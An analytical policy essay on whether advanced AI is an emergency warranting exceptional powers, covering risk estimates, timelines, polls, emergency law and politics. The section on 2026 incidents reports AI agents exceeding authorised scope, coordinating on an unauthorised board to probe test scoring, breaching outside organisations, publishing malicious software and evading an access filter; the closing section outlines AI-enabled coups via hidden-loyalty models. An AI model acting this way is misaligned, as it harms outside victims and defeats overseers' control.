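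It is fair to complain that these numbers are shaky. Researchers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope observations, but they have no comparable record for superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety researcher now at the AI Now Institute, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims and speculative calculations. However, they searched for papers in September 2024 and left out the blogs and company reports where much of the technical argument takes place.

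The economist Bryan Caplan defended this sort of guessing in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), though he didn't claim that anyone has the definitive numbers. He argued that if somebody calls two risks "serious", we can't tell which one worries them more, and that a person who has stated a number has to revise it when new evidence arrives. On that view, Christiano's 15 per cent is useful as a record of what he believes, even though nobody can verify it.

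These figures satisfy the first condition, unless one thinks they are worthless. The American nuclear regulator aims for reactors whose cores suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a damaged core usually kills far fewer people than a war. If 5 per cent is even roughly right, AI is much more dangerous than anything else that governments license. Neither that estimate nor a sceptic's figure of, say, 0.01 per cent is based on a record of past cases.

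### How near it is

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how near a danger has to be to count as an emergency. *Managing the Pandemic*, a study of Italy's response to Covid-19, defines a risk as a potential danger and an emergency as an actual one, and holds that emergency powers don't work well against risks. By that standard, superintelligence is a risk, because it doesn't exist.

Walzer used a looser standard when he defended Israel's first strike in June 1967, even though he thought Egypt probably did not intend to start a war itself. He held that fear alone is not enough, but that a threat is sufficient when somebody clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and when waiting would greatly magnify the risk. He refused to set a number of days or weeks and said only that people must still have choices but feel pressed.

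AI companies don't meet the requirement of intent, but several are openly preparing to build superintelligence. Whether waiting magnifies the risk depends on how soon they might succeed, and forecasts differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median chance of 80 per cent that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually accurate record on other questions, expected it in 2047. In July, the community forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032.

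The AI Futures Project is near the other end of the range of forecasts. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They presented it as a plausible path, and several thought a somewhat later date more likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an interviewer in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

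Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that was excellent at hacking and AI research but mediocre at law could be dangerous long before it met that definition. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its 2050 forecast is therefore weak evidence that the danger is decades away. Clark's figures may overstate how fast AI is advancing, since he works for a company whose value depends on fast progress.

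Measurements narrow the disagreement a little. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a model to complete it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated at least 16 hours, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

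When AI will be able to do month-long tasks depends on how fast the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At 4 months, AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2027. At 7 months, the average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach them in early 2028. These dates are less than a year apart, so anyone who trusts the trend should expect such systems soon either way.

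The trend is weaker evidence about catastrophe. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear measure of success, and a model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon. No number of hours marks the point at which AI could disempower humanity. A person can accept the whole trend and still think that taking over a country requires abilities that month-long programming tasks don't test.

### AI that does AI research

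The shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The developers say the loop has begun. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said people still set its research priorities, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

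Other evidence is less dramatic. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, but outsiders have checked few others.

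Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, would see it as a sign of a break with past technologies if AI systems materially improved their own training or deployment without human oversight. By the companies' own accounts, their systems haven't reached that point. But if the measurement is sound, a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months makes it hard to be confident that they won't reach it within a few years.

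### What the agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved real computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents had probably done it.

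On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, the first in April, during tests that people had set up wrongly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

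The UK AI Security Institute has tested such behaviour in simulation. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, a version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, by tampering with software that the targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The difference is large, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

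These cases show that agents can exceed the limits their developers intended and cooperate without being told to. A leading company needed a week after the attack to learn what its own systems had done. Joe Carlsmith had worried about groups of AI systems coordinating, which was mostly a theoretical concern until July.

The cases don't show systems seeking power or trying to stop people from shutting them down. Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it contained the agents, then paused part of its training for two weeks, and later cancelled the release of a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Yudkowsky would answer that systems too weak to win have no reason to try. That is true, but it also means the incidents can't confirm his view.

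To count as an emergency, advanced AI must pose a single harm that is both grave and near. AI agents have already carried out break-ins, but so far victims have lost money and work, and societies survive such losses. Losing human control would be grave enough, but the evidence that it is near consists of trends and the opinions of people who know the technology well. A speaker can easily make the case for an emergency by combining the nearness of the first harm with the gravity of the second. The break-ins support the intermediate claim that developers' control over their systems is already imperfect while the systems improve quickly. That is a strong reason to secure the companies' own tests urgently, and a weaker reason to remake the industry.

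### Whether ordinary procedure is too slow

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ordinary procedure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that its effects on society will take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

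Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the time people take to change how they work. Factories had electric power for nearly forty years before it showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers could not safely let them learn from crashes. Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes do the most harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays give institutions time to respond, as regulators did after the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" by adding rules that halt trading.

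Because the future of AI is uncertain, they want governments to gather evidence that would reduce the uncertainty, and to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. Backups, quick software repairs and better disease surveillance would be useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

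The common reply is that AI has progressed faster than cautious people expected. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI can't do something. But Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for sudden improvements in methods. Their prediction was about use, and the evidence so far supports it. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their profits had stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

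A better reply is that some harms don't depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI and much less while companies develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still inside a company's test, so the break-in didn't depend on customers changing how they work. AI research also takes place within a few companies that want to automate it and face little regulation when they do, so the delays that protect hospitals don't protect anyone from a mistake in a laboratory.

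Kapoor seems to accept part of this. Mediafax reports his view that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over cybersecurity specialists in the next few years, because defenders need time to adapt. Slow institutions can therefore be dangerous as well as protective, which is a reason to start building resilience early.

The European Union took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into a law in force, which is a long time if Clark is right about 2028. But legislatures can move fast once enough members agree about a danger, as Congress did with the bank rescue of 2008. Laws on AI usually stall because legislators disagree about whether they are needed. In those cases, an emergency power would bypass the disagreement, using the slow timetable as an excuse.

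Opinion on advanced AI is shifting, which weakens the case for bypassing it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That figure combines two very different positions, since Amodei wants to slow down and Yudkowsky wants to stop.

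International action is the hardest case. Treaties on dangerous technologies usually take years, so ordinary diplomacy may well be too slow if superintelligence is two or three years away. But an American president can't bind China by declaring an emergency, and domestic emergency powers would not speed up diplomacy much. Slow diplomacy therefore doesn't justify abandoning ordinary procedure at home.

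Makrehchi suggests watching whether audits, tests and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows. The record of 2026 is mixed, because companies disclosed and investigated their failures but then had more. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable, but possibly not its rarest and worst ones. If so, ordinary procedures are adequate for most of what AI does, but it is uncertain whether the third condition is met for the catastrophe that the emergency claims describe.

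### An illustrative calculation

People who disagree about these conditions can still ask how sure they would need to be before supporting a sweeping plan. The plan beats the ordinary route when

p × g × L > H

where p is the chance of catastrophe on the ordinary route, g is the plan's gain in the chance of averting it, L is the loss if it happens, and H is the extra harm the plan does. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the comparison works.

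Suppose the probability of catastrophe (p) is 0.1, the plan would reduce that probability by a fifth (g = 0.2), and the catastrophe's harm (L) is 100. The plan's expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. If the plan also adds a 5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, and such a tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is greater than the benefit. If p is 0.3, the benefit rises to 6 and exceeds the harm. The two are equal when p is 0.125.

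The 12.5 per cent threshold is in the middle of the range of estimates that informed people give. The median researcher's 5 per cent is below it, Christiano's 15 per cent is above it, and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent includes it, so two people with the same values could reach opposite conclusions about the plan. Speakers also tend to publish p but not g, though g affects the result just as much. If the plan improved the odds by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would double to 25 per cent.

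Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" gives a starting point for the tyranny term. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last a thousand more. His figure is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall in that time, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He reasoned that competing governments have to treat people well enough to keep them, and that people can compare one country's policies with another's.

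By Caplan's estimates, the most important feature of a plan is whether it would merge countries. His estimate for a single world state is 20 percentage points higher than his general estimate, while a treaty among countries that stay independent would add at most about 0.1 percentage points.

| Tyranny risk the plan adds | Harm, if tyranny costs 50 | Chance of catastrophe needed if the gain is 0.2 | Chance needed if the gain is 0.05 |
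| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points (countries stay independent) | 0.05 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 5 points (the example above) | 2.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 20 points (one world government) | 10 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

The table leaves out other harms, such as a war over enforcement or the loss of medicines that AI might have discovered, and either could outweigh 0.05. Caplan's figures are also guesses from 2008 about a thousand years, whereas Christiano was talking about three. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats the danger as real but a somewhat lower priority than the worst ones, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps. But AI surveillance could help a tyranny last inside a single country, and Caplan would miss that risk by focusing on the number of countries.

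Tyranny is also possible without the plan, since a company or government that reached superintelligence first might use it to rule everyone else. If the risk of tyranny were 3 per cent without the plan and 5 per cent with it, only the extra 2 points would count against the plan. Its harm would fall to 1, and it would be the better choice even at p = 0.1. Aschenbrenner's argument for beating China depends on a comparison of this kind, though a secret American project could raise both figures.

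The size of L doesn't affect the main comparison. Because the tyranny costs half of L, doubling L doubles both sides, and the threshold stays at 12.5 per cent. Counting the trillions of people who might live in the future therefore can't justify the plan, since a permanent tyranny would spoil their lives too, though it does make temporary costs, such as slower economic growth, look small. Caplan thought that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were exactly as bad, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

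Walzer's preference for milder measures makes a sweeping plan still harder to justify, because the plan must be better than a milder one, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose a modest treaty has a gain of only 0.05 and adds 0.1 points of tyranny risk. At p = 0.1, the treaty's net benefit is 0.45, while the sweeping plan's is minus 0.5. The sweeping plan has the higher net benefit only when p is above about 0.16.

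### False alarms and missed ones

Caplan worried most about false alarms that could be used to justify a world government. In a post on his blog, Bet On It, he quoted his own warning that "overblown doomsday worries" could do this and so lead to totalitarianism. He thought few problems had turned out to be as intolerable as people believed at the time. But he also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this scenario, and that of all the threats in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. His lack of concern about AI has held up less well than his lack of concern about totalitarianism.

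*Singleton*, a post on world government, raises the same worry as Bostrom, that such a government could become a tyranny, and counts a stable tyranny as an existential risk. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how people respond. If a government requires companies to report break-ins by their AI agents and the danger turns out to be small, the companies have wasted some time. If it builds a system to watch everyone's computers, the system may remain after the mistake is obvious.

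If superintelligence is a real emergency and humanity fails to treat it as one, it could lose everything. People also make rushed decisions after disasters they didn't prepare for. Six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the US Senate voted 98 to 1 to pass the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people would probably lead to broader powers, with less debate, than anything Congress is considering now. So people who care mainly about checks on government also have a reason to want some precautions early.

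False alarms can lead people to ignore real threats, which is the Cato Institute's main complaint about crying wolf. This happened in 1973 to Israel, Walzer's example of a country that was right to act on a warning in 1967. That spring, its army prepared for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had said that war was unlikely, and his standing rose. In early October he said so again, and the government did not call up its reserves until the morning of the 6th. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

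## Whether the emergency claim has weakened the checks on AI policy

Warnings that AI could end human life have been prominent in American politics since the spring of 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. That is long enough for the warnings to have affected the barriers that Scott thought held planners back: representative institutions, the private economy and the private sphere. Any of these barriers can weaken for reasons unrelated to these warnings, so officials' stated reasons matter as much as their actions.

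### The vote on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The industry lost 40 of them. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 limits or statements of opposition and defeated 13 proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a requirement to review large projects. Giella gives the midterm result as 46 of 47, but *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives those figures for the whole year up to 13 November.

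Most of the limits were modest. Only five banned data centres outright, and three paused them for six months. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force because the measures only recorded an opinion. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that many limits apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects projects already approved. Owners of existing sites may gain, since the limits keep out competitors.

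Still, the votes show that the barrier Scott considered most important is working. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. It also repeats a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Some of the disputes also led to recall elections, which Montminy has been tracking in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

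The emergency claim probably had little to do with public opposition to AI data centers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found in May that seven in ten adults opposed one in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*, which puts the sample at 1,000, reports that half of the opponents mentioned effects on resources such as water and electricity, while only 14 per cent mentioned dislike or distrust of AI.

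Opposition to local data centres also grew before the loudest warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that it rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and summer of 2026, while views on regulating AI barely changed. Each survey covered about 1,300 adults, and the second ended on 19 July, according to the centre's topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei called for a slower pace almost two months later.

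According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question covered both subjects together, so it doesn't measure how many people were voting about electricity bills. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an Ohio professor who found that worries about bills and the grid were equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition".

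### Legislatures and the president

California and New York have passed laws to address the worst risks of AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state and publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws went through the usual procedure, and both governors had resisted stronger versions.

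The warnings influenced some of the politicians behind state laws. The Cato Institute quotes JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, as saying that when experts and industry leaders "sound the alarm bell", "we should listen". Cato cites this as a sign of a "panicked sentiment". But these laws let outsiders see part of what AI companies are planning.

Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in, and other members have introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown mechanisms. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes Sanders's claim that 81 per cent of Americans think Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI. Congress can be faulted for investigating and arguing without legislating, but the emergency claim has not frightened it into giving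 up its powers.

Much of the pressure on these checks has come from President Trump, who rejects the warnings. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies were in a race with the country's adversaries and needed freedom from burdensome rules. Congress had already declined to block the state laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

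Trump's position hardened as the warnings grew. In September 2026 he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which amounts to substituting his own judgment for outside checks. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that he also dismissed the fear of AI escaping control as a sick conspiracy and said slowing down would help China.

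On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It removes no existing check, but it could persuade members of Congress that the matter is settled. Legislators were not party to it, so they have no role in judging the auditors.

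The European Union loosened its rules by ordinary legislation. A law in force since July 2026 delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, and its supporters argued mainly that the original rules cost businesses too much. Britain has no law on the most advanced models, and in September a parliamentary committee on human rights was still asking for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator.

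In August 2025 China's government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with targets of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It declared no emergency. The Communist Party needed no special powers to adopt the plan, and no opposition party or independent court could have stopped it. In that respect China in 2025 resembles Scott's peacetime cases more than the United States does.

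### Owners and private life

Owners still control the AI companies. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model, because their own managers decided to. Nobody outside the companies had the power to order these pauses, so private property is still a check on AI policy. The companies can also end the pauses whenever they like.

The American government has pressed harder on private owners for other reasons. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, citing national security. In November 2026, Pentagon leaders considered using the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post report based on unnamed officials and summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense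 Production Act*. The 1950 Act gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. One official said it could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, while another denied that the conversations had happened. Huang returned, and Trump said he had persuaded the board himself.

In February 2026, the Pentagon came into dispute with a private company, Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop these limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon argued, without appealing to the risk of extinction, that it should be free to put the models to any lawful use.

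### Emergency law applied to AI

Presidents have applied emergency law, or closely related laws, to AI and its power supply several times since 2023, but no president has declared an emergency because AI might destroy humanity.

| Date | Legal basis | What the government did | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | National emergency declared by Biden | Restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing | China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities |
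| October 2023 | Defense Production Act | Required developers to report training runs and safety tests for the most powerful models | National security, including models that evade human control |
| January 2025 | National emergency declared by Trump | Speeded up permits for energy projects | Inadequate energy supply, with rising demand from new technology |
| From May 2025 | Federal Power Act, emergency orders lasting up to 90 days | Kept old power plants running past their closing dates | Risk of electricity shortages, partly because of data centres |
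| February 2026 | Defense Production Act, as a threat | Tried to make Anthropic drop limits on military use | Military needs |
| November 2026 | Defense Production Act, as reported leverage | Considered pressing Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive | National security |

The reporting rule of 2023 is the only measure in the table that rested even partly on the fear of losing control of AI. Boak (2024) covered its introduction in January 2024 in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The rule made companies hand over information but did not stop them from doing anything. Biden can fairly be criticized for acting without a vote in Congress, but acting alone also made the rule easy to undo, and Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day in office.

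The other uses concerned China, energy or the military, as we would expect from Sears's work on threats to the nation. In January 2025, Trump used the language of emergency to speed up the building of AI. When OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion plan for data centres, he said he would help with emergency declarations because "we have to get this stuff built".

Trump has also used the energy emergency for purposes that have little to do with AI. According to Frudd's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (2026), he cited it on 22 October 2026 when he used the Defense Production Act to support oil production. He waived some of the Act's normal requirements at the same time. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* lists national defence and fuel supply as the reasons. A war with Iran had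 pushed up prices at the time.

A president can use most of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticises presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to turn a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for economic intervention. If that is right, a president who wanted to take control of AI companies would not need Sanders or Yudkowsky to convince the public first that AI is an emergency.

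State governors' emergency powers are a less visible risk. The Cato Institute notes that many state laws define a disaster to include almost any man-made event that threatens life or property, and let a governor restrict movement or take private property once a disaster is declared. It worries that fear of AI will make such declarations seem normal, but it gives no example of a governor making one over AI.

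### What the polls asked

The public fears AI, though the measured level of fear depends heavily on the question asked. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The news agency Interfax gives the other answers, with 15 per cent calling the risk very small, 7 per cent seeing none and 15 per cent unable to say.

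News reports often add the three highest answers and say that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity. This total combines people who expect extinction with people who see a moderate risk of it. Other polls worded the question differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent said yes when The Argument, a magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether extinction from AI was *likely*.

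Politico also asked what should happen next, and 48 per cent chose a pause while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. According to Cumhuriyet, respondents could say either that AI was already good enough and developers should suspend work to reduce the risks, or that work should continue because more advanced AI could bring important benefits. People who wanted AI to advance more slowly had no obvious answer. When Quinnipiac offered four answers, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped.

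These answers don't suggest that the public wants to abandon normal procedure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, which is ordinary regulation. The fear doesn't dominate people's politics either. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. That poll was taken months before the autumn's warnings, however, and the NBC exit poll, which asked a looser question, suggests that AI had become much more important to voters by November.

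Fear of AI is also becoming more partisan, which could later weaken Congress as a check. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives told pollsters they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Republican senators mostly failed to check Trump's border emergency in 2019, and a Democratic Congress might be just as indulgent towards a Democratic president who declared an emergency over AI.

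### What the warnings do to attitudes

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else people have read, which polls can't do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that only the content would differ.

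The headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significant after the correction, but the third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

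This counts against part of Kayser-Bril's complaint about distraction, since ordinary readers can apparently worry about both. But he was writing mainly about politicians, who have limited time and meet lobbyists, and the experiments did not include any. The second experiment also asked about support for governing AI, but the article doesn't report the result in its main text.

A longer warning can have a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds least. The audience had chosen to attend and already gave a very high estimate, so the study is weak evidence about the general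 public. It also measured opinions right after the event, when a speaker's influence is likely to be strongest.

Belief doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see what role they could play. Their message tests on 1,063 people support talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy, so they had reason to hope that some message would work.

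None of these studies shows whether a warning about AI makes people more willing to accept exceptional powers, the effect that matters most for the comparison with Scott. The nearest evidence comes from research on terrorism. In *Democracy at Risk* (2009), the political scientists Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister reported experiments in which people who saw news about terrorist threats became more supportive of strong leaders and of limits on civil liberties. Darren Davis and Brian Silver's *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004) used a national survey taken soon after the attacks of September 2001. People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties for security, but those who distrusted the government were much less willing.

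Those results may not carry over to AI. Terrorism has an enemy who can be arrested or bombed, whereas a warning about superintelligence may identify no enemy, or only companies that the listener already dislikes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust probably protects people from a plan run by the companies, but it could also make a government takeover of them popular.

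### The effect so far

The evidence since 2023 suggests that warnings about extinction have done little to weaken checks on the American government and have slightly strengthened outside checks on AI companies. The warnings helped produce two state laws, a short-lived reporting rule, some congressional inquiries and an accord without penalties. When officials more clearly tried to weaken a check, as with Trump's order against state AI laws and the threat to Anthropic, they cited national strength or military need.

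The warnings may have contributed to those attempts anyway. Someone who says that superintelligence could overpower every army on Earth is also describing the most powerful weapon ever built. Trump rejects the danger but has adopted the word, first in the name of the accord and then in a "Super Intelligence Force" he announced in October. Nobody knows how much of the race with China would exist if fewer people had warned about AI, though governments have rarely needed scientists' warnings to compete over a new weapon.

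The record is also short, and for most of it the president, who could declare an emergency, did not believe there was one. In November 2026, outages disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Sanders said these might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns. Trump said he wasn't worried, and his administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. A president who shared Sanders's fears and was more willing to bypass Congress could have responded very differently. Biden, who accepted a milder version of the warnings, did invoke the Defense Production Act.

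### When rulers no longer need people

The checks may also be holding because governments still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. During the coup of August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup then collapsed. Scott's peasants had much less power, but even they could flee or work slowly.

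Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading many people to help. They describe three main ways this might happen. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside a company could train a model with hidden loyalties, and copies of it might then spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could get exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

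This makes the record since 2023 less reassuring. Elections and courts have held up while every government needed millions of people to run it. That record may not carry over to a time when AI can do those people's work, just as test results from weaker AI models may not carry over to stronger ones. The argument applies as much to a company's chief executive as to a president, and in that respect it supports people who want outsiders to watch the companies.

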